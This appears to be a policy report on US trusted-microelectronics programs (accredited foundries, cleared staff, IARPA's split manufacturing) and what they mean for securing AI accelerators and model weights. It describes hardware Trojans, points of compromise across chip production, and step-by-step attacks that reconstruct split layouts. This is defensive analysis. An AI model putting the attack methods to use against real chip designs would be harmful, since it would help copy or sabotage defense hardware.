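# Trusted Microelectronics Programs of the US Department of Defense and Intelligence Community

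## How a chip is made and where it can be compromised

Trusted microelectronics programs are how the US Department of Defense and intelligence agencies try to obtain computer chips they can rely on. (The department has also used the name Department of War since 2025.) The chips go into radars, missiles, satellites and encryption equipment, and most of the companies able to make them get most of their business from other customers. An expert committee of the National Academies attributes much of the difficulty of obtaining these chips to volume in *Strategies to Enable Assured Access to Semiconductors for the Department of Defense* (2024). Advanced chipmaking is profitable when a factory makes very large numbers of a few products, but the department wants small numbers of many, so it has little leverage over the industry.

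Since 2004, the government has accredited factories and cleared their staff, divided fabrication between two factories, inspected finished chips, checked design and production data, and paid for leading-edge fabrication and packaging in the United States. Each of these methods protects some steps of production but not others.

### Who buys, and under what rules

Seven bodies come up repeatedly:

- The Defense Microelectronics Activity (DMEA) accredits the companies that handle custom defense chips and manages the Trusted Foundry program.
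- The Trusted Access Program Office (TAPO), a part of DMEA, runs the contracts through which government users order wafers, design blocks and some packaging and testing.
- The Pentagon's research and engineering office sets policy on hardware assurance and oversees the Joint Federated Assurance Center.
- The Joint Federated Assurance Center (JFAC) is a federation of defense organizations that helps programs find and fix vulnerabilities in hardware and software.
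- The National Security Agency (NSA) belongs to that federation, defines ways to test hardware, and writes the technical guides.
- The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA) funds high-risk research for the intelligence agencies, including work on splitting fabrication between factories.
- The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) does the same for the military, and had a hand in the prototyping service from which today's contract chipmaking industry grew.

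The Department of Defense's *Protection of Mission Critical Functions to Achieve Trusted Systems and Networks* (2024) sets the main buying rule for custom chips, or application-specific integrated circuits (ASICs), which engineers design for a single customer or use. A program that needs a custom chip for an important system must buy it from a Trusted supplier, meaning one that DMEA has accredited. If no such supplier is available, the head of the program's military service or agency has to approve the purchase after considering the risks. The rule does not cover off-the-shelf parts, which a manufacturer sells to anyone.

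The rule leaves out most of the microelectronics the military uses, judging by dated figures from the Department of Defense. A department briefing from the mid-2010s put custom chips at about 10% of the logic-bearing chips in defense systems. About 72% of the department's microelectronics were not custom, and most of those were field-programmable gate arrays (FPGAs), chips whose logic the buyer configures after manufacture. The department had no trusted supply chain for FPGAs at the time.

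It makes some sense to treat custom and off-the-shelf chips differently. A saboteur who alters an off-the-shelf chip can't easily tell which copies will end up in a missile, so anonymity gives these chips some protection. Glum (2024), in *Trusted Access to Microelectronics*, a paper for the Potomac Institute think tank, points out that a hostile supplier has more reason to tamper with custom chips that only defense systems use. A company that orders AI accelerators by the tens of thousands probably gets much less protection from anonymity, since its suppliers know who the customer is.

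### From requirements to a working chip

The program office and prime contractor for a custom radar signal-processing chip begin by writing requirements for what the chip must do, how fast, and under what heat or radiation. A spy who reads them learns what the radar can and can't detect before any circuit exists. A saboteur who edits them could ask for a debugging port that stays open in the field, and the port would pass every later check because it matches the requirements. NSA's first threat catalog for custom chips, published in August 2026, includes design requirements among its 18 categories of compromise, according to IC News' *NSA releases guidance to address threats in ASIC development*.

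Design comes next. Engineers describe the circuit in a hardware description language, which looks much like software code. Electronic design automation (EDA) programs turn that code into a netlist, a list of logic gates and the connections between them, and then into a layout, the shapes on every layer of the chip. The National Academies committee cites teams of 300 to 400 engineers for a complex chip and about 100 for a simpler one. Even teams of that size buy some ready-made blocks, known as third-party IP (for "intellectual property"), either as code or as finished layout. When a factory supplies the finished layout, the buyer sometimes sees only the block's size and connection points, according to the National Security Agency's *DoD Microelectronics* (2022). According to Trusted Access Program Office guidance, no certification process exists for the blocks the office buys. The office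 requires full views of each block so that worried customers can vet it themselves.

This stage is attractive to attackers because the design is still in readable form. A thief gets the most understandable copy of it, and someone who can add code to it can add almost any malicious function. The National Security Agency considers any internet-connected network, or any single American without a security clearance, an easy point of access. It considers up to six person-years of expert work a minimal investment for a nation-state.

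A hardware Trojan is a deliberate malicious change to a chip's design or manufacture. It typically has a trigger, the condition that activates it, and a payload, the action it then takes, such as leaking a key, corrupting a result or shutting the chip down. Cyberagentur's *OevIT Vorstudien Los 4 Lieferketten* (2026), a supply-chain study from Germany's cybersecurity innovation agency, covers classifications of Trojans by physical form, activation and action.

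Activation matters most for the next step, verification, in which engineers simulate the design and compare its behavior with the requirements. These engineers have the whole design and the expected answers, so a spy among them could steal both, and a saboteur could quietly drop a test. Even honest verification is much better at showing that the chip does what it should than at showing that it does nothing else. If a Trojan waits for one particular 64-bit number, random testing at a billion inputs per second would take almost 600 years, on average, to hit it. A precise trigger therefore hides the Trojan and lets the attacker control when it acts, whereas a less precise one may go off by accident or during routine tests.

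At tape-out, the design team releases the finished layout to the factory. Specialists there or at a separate mask shop adjust the shapes for the optics and write them onto masks, plates that each carry the pattern for one layer. Small customers often share a set of masks, in which case an aggregator handles all their designs and places them side by side on one multi-project wafer. Anyone handling a layout at this stage can copy the complete geometry, from which a skilled team can reconstruct the netlist. A change to a mask affects every chip made with it and happens after the designers have finished checking their own files. They can check again once they have prototype chips, and the Trusted Access Program Office's *Dedicated Foundry Prototype Runs* states that a customer must complete a prototype run before going into production. However, good prototypes do not protect against someone who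 alters a mask or a process afterwards.

The first half of wafer fabrication, the front end of line, builds the transistors and the lowest wires, and it needs the most expensive equipment. Process engineers, maintenance staff and equipment vendors all have some access to the line. A dishonest manufacturer could run extra wafers and keep them for study or sale. It could also add gates in unused space on the die, or make a change that is much harder to see. *Protect Your Chip Design Intellectual Property* (Knechtel, Patnaik and Sinanoglu, 2019) describes cells that look identical but compute different functions because the manufacturer has varied the impurities in the silicon. Defenders developed these cells to hide their designs from copyists, but a saboteur could use the same technique to hide a Trojan.

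The back end of line then adds the upper wiring layers that connect the gates. A saboteur here could reroute a signal, or thin a wire so that it fails after a year or two in service. A thief would gain far more from having both the front end and the back end than from having either alone. The front end alone is, in the words of Knechtel and colleagues, a "sea of largely unconnected gates", and the back end alone is wiring with no information about the gates. Usually one factory makes both and sees the whole design.

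Testers probe the finished wafer, a saw cuts it into dies, an assembly house puts the good dies into packages, and testers check the packaged chips. An assembly house could swap a die for a lookalike or add a second die that monitors the first. A test house could pass bad parts or sell rejects as good ones. It could also learn about the design from the test patterns it needs, which are sets of inputs with their correct outputs. Knechtel and colleagues describe an attack in which researchers worked out the function of deliberately disguised gates by analyzing the test patterns, without a working chip to query.

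In the last step, configuration, someone loads the chip's serial number, secret keys and firmware, and for an FPGA the file that holds the entire logic design. An attacker at this step could copy every unit's keys, or replace the FPGA's design file without altering the silicon. The chip then goes through shipping and storage and into the field, where anyone who obtains one can take it apart. Researchers have read out a secured memory with a scanning electron microscope.

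### Four meanings of "trusted"

People who ask for a trusted chip may want quite different things. Glum distinguishes accessibility, integrity and confidentiality, and security engineers usually add availability. The radar chip can supply an example of each:

- Confidentiality fails if an adversary copies the layout, works out which signals the radar looks for, and builds a jammer to match.
- Integrity fails if the chip contains a backdoor that makes the radar ignore one type of aircraft.
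- Availability fails if the chips stop working in the field, for instance because someone built them to die on a certain date.
- Guaranteed access, which is what Glum means by accessibility, fails if war breaks out and no factory will make more of them.

Carmakers cancelled chip orders during the pandemic, then couldn't get enough chips when demand returned in 2020 and 2021. Unlike carmakers, the Pentagon can place priority-rated orders, which a manufacturer must legally fill before commercial ones, but this helps only if a suitable factory is subject to US law.

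Securing one of these properties doesn't guarantee the others. A factory in Arizona improves access, but as Glum says, American fabrication alone won't keep malicious insertions out of a chip. Hardware assurance, the term used in most of the official guidance, is also narrower than trust. The National Security Agency defines it as evidence-supported confidence that a device has no unexpected characteristics or behaviors through which an adversary could influence a system. The definition covers integrity and, because it extends to denial of service, sabotaged availability. It mostly leaves out confidentiality. Rambus, which sells chip designs and security technology, notes that NSA's 2026 guide for custom chips generally treats confidentiality as a separate security matter.

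This distinction is awkward for AI because the secret a frontier developer most wants to keep is the model's weights, the learned numbers that make up the model. The weights are data that passes through the chip, not part of its design, so hiding an accelerator's layout does fairly little to protect them. A Trojan that leaks the key protecting the weights would be a failure of integrity first and of confidentiality second, so methods for finding Trojans are more relevant here than methods for keeping designs secret.

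### What is inside an AI accelerator

An AI accelerator, a processor for training and running large AI models, consists of many dies in one package, whereas the radar chip was a single die. Each kind of die has its own route through the steps above. Nvidia's B200, announced in 2024, is a typical example.

Two compute dies do the arithmetic. There are two because a lithography machine can pattern only somewhat under 900 square millimeters in one exposure, so a bigger processor requires joining dies together. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes the compute dies for most leading accelerators outside China. It makes them mainly in Taiwan, although its Arizona plant began producing wafers for the same Nvidia product family in 2025.

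Eight stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) sit next to the compute dies and hold the model's weights while the accelerator is working. Each stack consists of memory dies on top of a base die that manages the data traffic. SK Hynix and Samsung, both South Korean, supply most of the world's HBM. The third maker, Micron, is American but makes much of its memory in Asia. In the newest generation, HBM4, the base die has become a logic chip, and SK Hynix buys its base dies from TSMC. The base die is therefore another place where a Trojan could be inserted, and the weights pass directly through it.

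Compute dies and memory need thousands of connections, finer than a circuit board can provide, so they sit on an interposer, a layer with very dense wiring, or on small silicon bridges set into the layer beneath them. Joining dies in this way is called advanced packaging, and TSMC does most of it for accelerators, largely in Taiwan. The substrate underneath is a laminated board that spreads the connections out to a scale the server's circuit board can use. Specialist firms such as Ibiden in Japan or Unimicron in Taiwan usually supply it.

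A B200 holds 74 dies, counting eight memory dies and a base die in every stack but not any silicon in the layer that joins them. According to Rambus, NSA's 2026 guide mainly covers single-die packages, and multi-chip modules and 3D packaging are outside its primary scope, though parts of it may still apply to them.

AI accelerators are close to a worst case for these programs because they are off-the-shelf, leading-edge products, most of their parts come from Asia, and buyers want far more of them than any defense program has ever ordered. The National Academies committee wrote in 2024 that, as long as foreign companies lead in fabrication, the department can have secure and "trusted" chips or the most advanced ones, but not both in the same chip. AI developers would need both to reach Security Level 5 (SL5), the top of RAND's 2024 scale for protecting model weights from the most capable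 states. Can any of the government's methods supply accelerators in the quantities frontier developers use, with enough assurance to keep such a state away from the weights?

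## The Trusted Foundry: accredited factories and cleared staff

In 1990 the National Security Agency opened its own chip factory, the Special Processing Laboratory, at its headquarters in Fort Meade, Maryland, with the American chipmaker National Semiconductor running the line (Blessing, *A Recent History of US Semiconductor Policy, 1980-2025*, 2025). Owning the factory is the most direct way to keep a design secret, because the files and wafers never have to leave government property. But a chip factory has to replace much of its equipment every few years to stay current, and it needs a steady flow of wafers to pay for that. By 1998 the agency was looking for outside business to fill the line, according to a trade-press article that Blessing cites. Glum writes that the plant eventually closed because it was obsolete and too expensive to run and upgrade without commercial work.

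The next plan was to use a factory owned by someone else. In a memo of October 2003, Paul Wolfowitz, then the Pentagon's second-ranking official, asked for a strategy for obtaining trusted chips. According to the Department of Defense's *Assured Microelectronics Policy* (2014), a report to the Senate, he directed the department to find existing plants that could qualify as trusted sources of custom chips, develop ways to check a chip's integrity, and help keep the US commercial chip industry healthy. In January 2004, the Pentagon issued interim guidance and started a pilot project with NSA. The pilot led to the Trusted Access Program Office and a contract with IBM.

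Mak (2015) explained in *Trusted Defense Microelectronics*, her testimony for the Government Accountability Office (GAO), that IBM was the only US-based company that could make the leading-edge chips the military and the intelligence agencies wanted. According to Glum, IBM received two contracts, one for access to the factory, including shared wafers for small orders, and one for security. The Pentagon and the intelligence agencies shared the cost. Because IBM also made chips for other customers, the government no longer had to fund a whole factory by itself.

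The military needs older processes too, because its weapons stay in service for decades, and it needs companies that design, package and test chips. The program began accrediting such companies in 2006.

### What accreditation examines

DMEA's *Trusted Supplier Program*, the agency's public description of the scheme, defines trust as confidence that comes from "assessing the integrity of the people and processes" behind a chip. DMEA therefore assesses the supplier, and accreditation doesn't require anyone to examine the chips that come out. A trusted source has to do four things:

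- Keep a documented chain of custody for its chips, whether or not they are classified.
- Make sure there is no reasonable threat of a disruption in supply.
- Prevent changes to the chips, deliberate or accidental.
- Protect the chips from reverse engineering and from anyone trying to find out what they do or where they are vulnerable.

These promises cover confidentiality, integrity and guaranteed access. An alliance of accredited suppliers described DMEA's checks in *Building Mission Assurance with Trusted Suppliers* (2024), a slide deck for a National Defense Industrial Association conference. The site and the people who handle the work need security clearances. To clear a site, the government looks at who owns and controls the company, and to clear a person, it investigates their background. The company also needs a configuration management system, which records the approved version of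 each design file, mask and process recipe, so that an unapproved change should show up as a mismatch. Other requirements include a written chain-of-custody plan, controls on the manufacturing process, and internal and external audits. DMEA reviews each accreditation every year.

At a 2015 hearing, a congressman asked whether the Pentagon keeps its own people at the foundries, as it does at some weapons plants, or checks the chips when they arrive. Kristen Baldwin, a senior Pentagon engineering official, answered by describing accreditation, which she called a sort of "seal of approval" (House Armed Services Committee, hearing transcript, *Assessing DOD's Assured Access to Microelectronics in Support of U.S. National Security*, 2015).

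Accredited suppliers pay for their own security arrangements. Blessing notes that, unlike IBM, they got no yearly contract with guaranteed business and could only use their accreditation when bidding. Industry officials told GAO that programs had made little use of suppliers other than IBM, mainly because the others didn't have the same technology. The list of accredited suppliers still grew, and by September 2023 it had 83 companies, including 16 foundries, according to an earlier deck from the same alliance, NDIA's *Building Mission Assurance with Trusted Suppliers* (2023).

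DMEA also sorts suppliers into categories. It accredited GlobalFoundries' plant in Malta, New York, as a Category 1A Trusted Supplier, Semiconductor Digest reported. Neither that announcement nor DMEA's program page defines the label. According to the announcement, the plant had to show that its security processes, equipment and oversight were strict enough for it to accept and protect sensitive information and make uncompromised chips. Category 1A is best read as describing how a site handles sensitive work, and it doesn't measure how likely a given chip is to be free of Trojans.

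### How a classified design moves through a commercial factory

If the radar chip from the previous section contains a classified circuit, the program office first has to request trusted handling in the contract. The Department of Defense warned in 2014 that an accredited supplier doesn't automatically use its trusted procedures, and advised programs to specify a "trusted flow" in the statement of work. GlobalFoundries offers commercial, export-controlled and Trusted flows. A program that forgets the clause could get chips that an accredited factory handled without its trusted procedures.

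The program can then contract with an accredited company for each step of production, or with one accredited broker that arranges them all. Every step needs its own accreditation because the layout could leak from a mask shop even if the foundry is cleared. The Trusted Access Program Office can arrange work classified up to Secret, according to Glum, and can supply advisers with Top Secret clearances.

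The factory has to track masks and wafers as closely as it tracks the design files. The accredited suppliers say they log materials and personnel and use "line-of-sight monitoring", which presumably means a cleared person watches the material whenever it isn't locked away. Wafers are harder to watch than a box of masks because they spend weeks or months going in and out of closed machines, and for much of that time the factory has to rely on its logs.

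Scrap needs the same care because a wafer that fails its tests still carries the design and could be stolen for it. The suppliers' chain-of-custody records therefore run from the acquisition of materials to their disposal, and federal rules require contractors to destroy classified material so that nobody can reconstruct it. Counting wafers also helps guard against overproduction. If 25 enter the line, the records should account for all 25, whether as finished chips, samples or scrap.

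The access office's other job is to make small orders affordable. If a set of masks costs $2 million and a program needs 50 chips, the masks alone cost $40,000 per chip. If 20 programs of the same size share a multi-project wafer, the mask cost falls to $2,000 per chip. The office combines requests from different projects into a single run at GlobalFoundries, where its contract gives it priority. It has also negotiated volume discounts in advance for programs that go on to production.

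Small orders remain expensive. In written answers after the 2015 hearing, Baldwin said that a 3-by-4-millimeter chip might cost less than $290 in a dedicated prototype run on one process, or more than $3,300 in a shared run on an advanced one. She said a commercial customer ordering similar volumes would pay about the same. So most of the cost seems to come from the small quantities rather than security, although the price of a chip may not include everything the government spends on security.

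### What programs have to buy

The buying rule described in the previous section is in Instruction 5200.44, which the department first issued in 2012. It applies to national security systems, to any system where a loss of confidentiality, integrity or availability would have a high impact, and to others that senior officials consider critical to military or intelligence missions. For each such system, the program works out which functions are critical to the mission and which components those functions depend on. If one of those components is a custom chip, the rule on Trusted suppliers applies.

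The 2012 version had no exception to that rule. The 2024 version added the one for cases where no accredited supplier is available. This matters most for new technology, because if no accredited supplier offers a process, every custom chip that needs it has to go through the exception.

In practice the rule was never as strict as it sounds. Blessing writes that the department has often waived the use of Trusted suppliers to save money or time, and that it has published no thresholds for how much trust a system needs. The accredited suppliers point out that the policy binds the department's own organizations but applies to contractors only if it is written into their contracts. The rule also covers a smaller share of chips than the earlier 10% figure suggests. That figure counted only chips that contain logic, whereas the 2014 report to the Senate put custom chips at less than 2% of all microcircuits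 the department acquires.

A second instruction, the Department of Defense's *Assured Access to Trusted Microelectronics* (2025), loosened the system further. It lets the services and agencies meet their needs through accredited suppliers, evidence about the chip, or another risk-based method that the head of the organization approves. Custom chips must still come from accredited suppliers when those are available.

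### How the program lost the leading edge

The IBM arrangement depended on IBM staying in the business, and the Pentagon had little power to make it stay. Mak told Congress that a leading-edge factory costs several billion dollars to build and can cost several billion more each year to operate. Andre Gudger, the Pentagon's acting head of industrial policy, said that updating an existing plant typically cost $5 billion to $10 billion. According to Baldwin, the number of major leading-edge foundries had fallen from about ten to about four in a decade.

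The Pentagon was a small customer by comparison, with less than 1% of the market by Gudger's estimate. The accredited suppliers' 2023 slides use industry figures to put the share for government as a whole at 2%. In 2015, the government was paying contractors about $65 million a year for Trusted services, or about 1.3% of the cost of one $5 billion upgrade.

The contract gave the government little protection either. Gudger first told the committee that IBM had a ten-year contract. Baldwin corrected him, saying that it was a one-year contract with ten option years and that IBM, the only bidder, wouldn't agree to more. Jackie Speier, the subcommittee's senior Democrat, was appalled. But a firmer contract might not have changed the outcome, because IBM expected, by Gudger's account, to lose $750 million a year if it kept the business, and the government could not legally force a company to keep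 losing money.

In October 2014 IBM announced that it would pay GlobalFoundries, a US-based company owned by an investment fund of the Abu Dhabi government, to take over its chip factories. The deal closed in July 2015. At the time, 139 government programs were using the factories through the access office, and 120 of those programs required Trusted services.

The government preserved the arrangement by legally insulating the factories from their foreign owner. The factories went into a US subsidiary, and, according to Glum, a board of approved American citizens stood between the subsidiary and the owner. The department moved the contract to the subsidiary. An IBM unit that was not part of the sale continued to oversee security, and the Defense Security Service, which handled contractor clearances, added rules on visitors, exports and joint business ventures.

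According to Glum, the accreditation model allows only companies wholly owned and operating in the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia or New Zealand. GlobalFoundries didn't meet this requirement. If a board of US citizens is enough to get around it, a similar arrangement could in principle cover an American plant owned by a Taiwanese or South Korean company. Samsung and Intel were already making state-of-the-art chips in the United States in 2015, but neither company's foundry belonged to the program.

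Pentagon officials and GAO disagreed about how long access would last. Gudger was comfortable that it would continue for the next few years, but Mak wasn't convinced that it would last even one. GAO had found no near-term alternative to the former IBM plants, and it faulted the department for relying on a single supplier a decade after the Defense Science Board, a Pentagon advisory panel, called for urgent action. As a precaution, the department asked the services, NSA and the National Reconnaissance Office in November 2015 to budget for lifetime buys, in which a program orders all the chips it will ever need while the factory still makes them.

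Gudger was right about the short term, since the factories kept delivering. Mak's longer-term worry was also justified. In August 2018 GlobalFoundries stopped developing its 7 nm process, which would have required billions of dollars more in investment, and decided to offer nothing smaller than 12 nm. As a result, the access office could no longer promise its customers leading-edge chips.

Two months later the Potomac Institute for Policy Studies' *Trusted State-of-the-Art Foundry Access* (2018) warned that the program might lose GlobalFoundries altogether. The company had not made a profit since its founding in 2009, the Trusted contract brought in an estimated 2% or less of its revenue, and either side could end the contract at each annual renewal. The institute found that the department had no plan for losing the company. GlobalFoundries stayed, but in 2019 it agreed to sell its plant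 in East Fishkill, New York, one of the two Trusted factories it had taken over from IBM.

GlobalFoundries ran its best remaining process at Malta, a plant it had built itself. DMEA accredited Malta, including its 12 nm process, only in 2023. AMD had been selling desktop processors made on that process since 2018, so consumers could buy 12 nm chips from GlobalFoundries about five years before the Pentagon could get Trusted ones.

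In September 2023 the department awarded GlobalFoundries a new ten-year contract worth up to $3.1 billion. It covers processes of 12 nm and larger, along with design blocks and other support. GlobalFoundries said the first commitment was $17.3 million, about 0.6 percent of the maximum. Even if the government spends the full amount, the total will be about a fifth of the $15 billion or more that GlobalFoundries says it has invested in Malta alone.

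The newest accredited node still appears to be 12 nm. DMEA's director called it the most advanced available from a Trusted supplier when Malta won its accreditation, and a chart the suppliers presented in October 2024 listed Trusted suppliers at 12 nm but none at 10, 7 or 5 nm. Nvidia last used a 12 nm process for its top data-center chip in the V100, announced in 2017. The Pentagon has turned to Intel for newer processes under a separate program called the Secure Enclave.

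### Whether cleared people make a trustworthy chip

Accreditation also relies on people who have passed a background check, and who work under supervision, not to sabotage the product. A newer factory wouldn't fix that weakness. Edward Snowden had a Top Secret clearance when he copied NSA files in 2013. Clearances reduce the chance of hiring a spy but can't rule it out, and they don't stop an adversary who has stolen an honest engineer's password.

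An insider at a chip factory might be able to sabotage a chip with a small change. Brett Hamilton, the Navy's chief engineer for trusted microelectronics, told the House committee that a single failing transistor could potentially disable a whole chip. He said a hidden kill switch is harder because the attacker needs to know a lot about the design. Cleared insiders are the most likely to have that knowledge, and if one of them alters a chip, the accreditation gives the buyer no independent way to detect it. Such objections helped push the department toward "zero trust" in 2020, under which it would judge chips by evidence instead of by who made them.

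The accredited suppliers reply that clearances are only one layer. A saboteur would also have to get past logs, monitoring, configuration records and auditors, and would risk prison. Their methods can prevent an attack before or during fabrication, whereas inspection can only find one afterwards. Glum adds that approving suppliers in advance saves programs from reviewing every part, which could delay them by years. He also says that in more than 15 years no known malicious part has come from an accredited supplier.

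That record is only as reliable as the search behind it, and according to the department's own 2014 report, conventional tests won't uncover flaws deliberately hidden inside a chip. The record would look the same whether the program had worked or an attack had succeeded unnoticed, so it does little to show which happened.

The suppliers' better argument is that an ordinary commercial factory has insiders too, with less vetting and probably looser records. Hamilton also told the committee that "we can't really test our way out of this problem". Accreditation very likely makes sabotage harder, but nobody can say by how much, so a program manager can't tell whether the remaining risk is acceptable for a nuclear missile or only for a truck radio.

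The case for accreditation is much stronger for secrecy. Examining a finished chip can't show whether someone copied its layout, so there is no real substitute for controlling who sees it. The suppliers call their approach "the current standard for confidentiality", which seems fair. But accreditation mainly protects the layout, while the main secret in AI accelerators is the model weights. The ownership rule would also exclude TSMC and the South Korean memory makers.

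## Split manufacturing and IARPA's Trusted Integrated Chips program

The government can accredit only factories it can clear, and none of the accredited ones appears to make chips below 12 nm. Split manufacturing lets chip designers use more advanced factories without trusting them. A commercial foundry, possibly abroad, makes the transistors and the lowest wires, then ships the unfinished wafers to a trusted factory that adds the remaining wires. The first foundry has every gate but only some of the connections between them. In theory, that stops it from copying the design, selling extra chips, or working out where a hardware Trojan would do the most harm.

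The trusted factory can be older because wires get coarser toward the top of a chip. *Trusted Integrated Chips (TIC)* (Polla, 2011) lists the first metal layer at the same fine spacing as the transistors, the middle layers at 1.5 times that spacing, and the top layers at from twice that spacing to 2 microns. Engineers number the layers from the bottom, so in a split after M3, the first foundry makes metal layers 1 to 3. A low split hides more of the circuit but requires the trusted factory to make fine wires. Polla conceded that the first wiring layers need a factory as capable as the one that made the transistors.

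### IARPA's program and its chips

*A Survey on Split Manufacturing* (Perez and Pagliarini, 2020) traces split manufacturing to a white paper that Carnegie Mellon and Stanford sent to DARPA around 2006. IARPA adopted the idea and presented the Trusted Integrated Chips program to potential contractors in July 2011. Dennis Polla, the program manager, said the intelligence agencies should be able to get the best available performance from foreign foundries, with "near 100% assurance" that nobody had added malicious circuitry.

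The plan covered 48 months. An 18-month first phase would start at a conservative node such as 130 nm, and two 15-month phases would then progress to 22 nm. Contractors could work on split manufacturing itself, disguising the front end, checking the finished chips, or stacking dies. Sandia National Laboratories would collect the designs and coordinate the two foundries. In Polla's slides, the untrusted foundry used 15 to 25 masks and the trusted foundry used one to eight.

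Polla also described a more radical option, in which the foreign foundry would make only a uniform grid of transistors. The grid would reveal nothing about the design and be easy to inspect, but the finished chip would be considerably worse.

IARPA's archived program page, *Trusted Integrated Chips (TIC)*, lists seven prime contractors: Carnegie Mellon, Cornell, Stanford, the University of Southern California, LGS Innovations, Northrop Grumman and Raytheon Vision Systems. Their interests extended beyond security. IARPA (2011) had invited designs that combined ordinary silicon logic with photonics, tiny mechanical devices or superconducting junctions, and most of the teams added such technology to their split chips. Semiconductor Digest's *IFTLE 167 IARPA Trusted Integrated Chips program (TIC); The Apple A7* reported in October 2013 that GlobalFoundries had made the front ends and IBM's plant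 in Burlington, Vermont, had made the wiring. Raytheon then added an image sensor, Northrop Grumman added millimeter-wave circuits, and Stanford added an experimental type of memory. The program was moving to 65 nm at the time and planned to reach 28 nm in mid-2014.

Carnegie Mellon's team made the most careful comparison. It built a small memory and a 15-bit digital-to-analog converter at 130 nm, once with split manufacturing and once entirely at GlobalFoundries in Singapore. According to Perez and Pagliarini, ten measured memory chips from the split process ran at the same clock speed as the conventional ones, took up 75% of the area and used 88% of the power. The savings came from a new memory design method that the team used only for the split version, so they are not evidence for or against splitting. The two versions of the converter differed by no more than measurement noise.

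Cornell's chip was an asynchronous FPGA, in which the parts signal one another when data is ready instead of following a common clock. A 65 nm version was made by split manufacturing without any disguise. The researchers tested disguises only in simulation, on an adder, where evening out the cells' size and spacing increased the area by 55% and cut the speed by 14%. Across the Carnegie Mellon and Cornell demonstrations, Perez and Pagliarini report almost no manufacturing faults and a performance loss of about 5%.

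Those figures come from small test chips. When Sandia tested a larger chip with eight metal layers around 2017, every die on every wafer failed. One foundry had made the transistors and metal layers M1 to M4, and another, Novati in Texas, had added M5 to M8. *Failure Analysis and Process Verification of High Density Copper ICs*, by Walraven, Jenkins and colleagues, describes the chip and cites IARPA's program as background, but doesn't say that the chip was part of it.

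Some of the failures had little to do with the split. Novati's etching had broken through a thin protective layer, and the copper underneath had oxidized, which left connections open. The short circuits came from the hand-over. The first foundry had capped its wafers with 35 nanometers of silicon nitride for shipping. Novati damaged this cap by putting the wafers face down on a vacuum chuck to roughen their backs. Cleaning fluid then got in and dissolved copper from some of the M4 wires. The empty channels collapsed, and copper from the next layer pooled in the dips and joined wires that should have been separate.

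The first foundry responded with a three-layer cap more than 13 times as thick, and Novati switched to a holder that touches only the wafer's edge. When Walraven and colleagues wrote their paper, the open circuits had been fixed but work on the shorts continued. Each company's handling was presumably fine for its own wafers. Similar problems might arise with any new pair of foundries, at least at first.

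A working group of government and industry engineers reached a similar view in NDIA's *New Methods to Instill Trust in Commercial Semiconductor Fabrication* (2017). Someone from Sandia chaired its subcommittee on split fabrication, so the subcommittee knew the work well. The group argued that every new pairing of front end and back end is in effect a new process technology, which somebody has to develop and qualify. Customers also expect a library of proven design blocks, and the group cited an estimate that the industry spends about $500 million a year developing such blocks for TSMC's processes alone. The two foundries would also have to share some of their most sensitive process information. NDIA saw "no visible near-term likelihood" for the case that interested IARPA, in which an untrusted foundry makes the front end.

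By then the original pairing had lost much of its purpose, because GlobalFoundries had taken over IBM's factories and owned both the untrusted plant in Singapore and the trusted one in Vermont.

### How well the missing wires stay hidden

If the split cuts ten wires, each running from one gate's output to another gate's input, the first foundry can see ten loose outputs and ten loose inputs. The first output could go to any of ten inputs, the second to any of the remaining nine, and so on, which gives 10! = 3,628,800 possible pairings. With 500 wires the number is 500!, or about 10 to the power of 1,134, which is too many for any computer to try.

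But some pairings are more likely than others, because layout software puts connected gates close together to make wires shorter, which makes them faster and reduces power use. In superblue1, an industrial test design with 847,000 gates, half of all connected gates are within 2.85 microns of each other (Patnaik, Ashraf and colleagues, *Raise Your Game for Split Manufacturing*, 2018). If closeness narrows each of the ten outputs to two plausible inputs, at most 1,024 (2^10) pairings remain.

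In 2013 Rajendran, Sinanoglu and Karri turned this into the first proximity attack. Their attacker works at the untrusted foundry and has the front-end layout, the cell library and the manufacturing rules, but no finished chip. The design consists of blocks with relatively few wires between them, and the attacker wants to restore those wires. As Perez and Pagliarini describe it, the attack goes like this:

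1. Convert the layout into a list of gates and the connections already visible, and identify the blocks.
2. Pick any loose input of a block, or any loose output of the whole chip.
3. List everything that could drive it, meaning the loose outputs of other blocks and the chip's own unused inputs.
4. Cross off any candidate that would create a loop in which a signal feeds back into itself without passing through a storage element, since designers almost never allow this.
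5. Connect the closest remaining candidate, update the circuit, and return to step 2 until nothing is loose.

The researchers tried this on ISCAS-85, a set of small circuits published in the 1980s for research on chip testing. On average, the method restored 96% of the missing connections. It got all of them right in the smallest circuit, which has six gates, and 94% in c7552, which has 3,513.

The attack takes the nearest candidate each time, even if that uses up an output that another input needs more. It also relies on the division into blocks, but modern design tools often flatten a chip into a single mass of gates. Wang and colleagues therefore treated the problem as a network flow in work published between 2016 and 2018. Their algorithm gives each possible connection a weight based on its distance, then finds the set of connections with the lowest total weight for the whole chip. Each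 output has a limited capacity because a gate can drive only so much load. They also used the direction in which cut wires point and ruled out connections that would make the chip too slow. On a flattened c7552, the older attack restored 42% of the connections and the new one restored 93%.

In *Attacking Split Manufacturing from a Deep Learning Perspective*, Li, Knechtel and colleagues (2020) then trained a neural network to find the hints, using nine complete layouts for training and five more for validation. For each loose input, the program selects 31 candidate outputs. The network receives 27 numbers about each pair, such as distances, wire lengths and loads, along with images of the nearby wiring at three scales. It scores the candidates against one another and picks the best. Classifying each pair separately as connected or unconnected would work badly, because a network that labeled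 every pair "unconnected" would be right 30 times out of 31.

On the circuits that both methods could finish, the neural network restored 11.1% of the connections after a split at M1, compared with 9.2% for network flow. After a split at M3, it restored 66.4%, compared with 59.2%. The gain in speed was larger, with the average attack at M1 taking 11 seconds instead of almost four hours.

Both methods do much better at M3 because more of the wiring is visible. In c7552, loose inputs fall from 2,008 to 296. The table shows how much the results depend on the circuit and the split. The rows for deep learning and for the rerun of network flow come from Li and colleagues, and the others from Perez and Pagliarini.

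| Attack | Circuit | Gates | Split after | Missing connections restored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proximity, 2013 | c7552, in blocks | 3,513 | not stated | 94% |
| Proximity, rerun 2018 | c7552, flattened | 3,513 | not stated | 42% |
| Network flow, 2018 | c7552, flattened | 3,513 | not stated | 93% |
| Network flow, rerun 2019 | c7552 | 3,513 | M1 / M3 | 12% / 50% |
| Deep learning, 2019 | c7552 | 3,513 | M1 / M3 | 11% / 72% |
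| Network flow, 2018 | b18 | 94,249 | not stated | 17% |
| Deep learning, 2019 | b18 | 94,249 | M1 / M3 | 5% / 24% |
| Placement proximity, 2016 | superblue1 | 847,000 | M2 | 5% |
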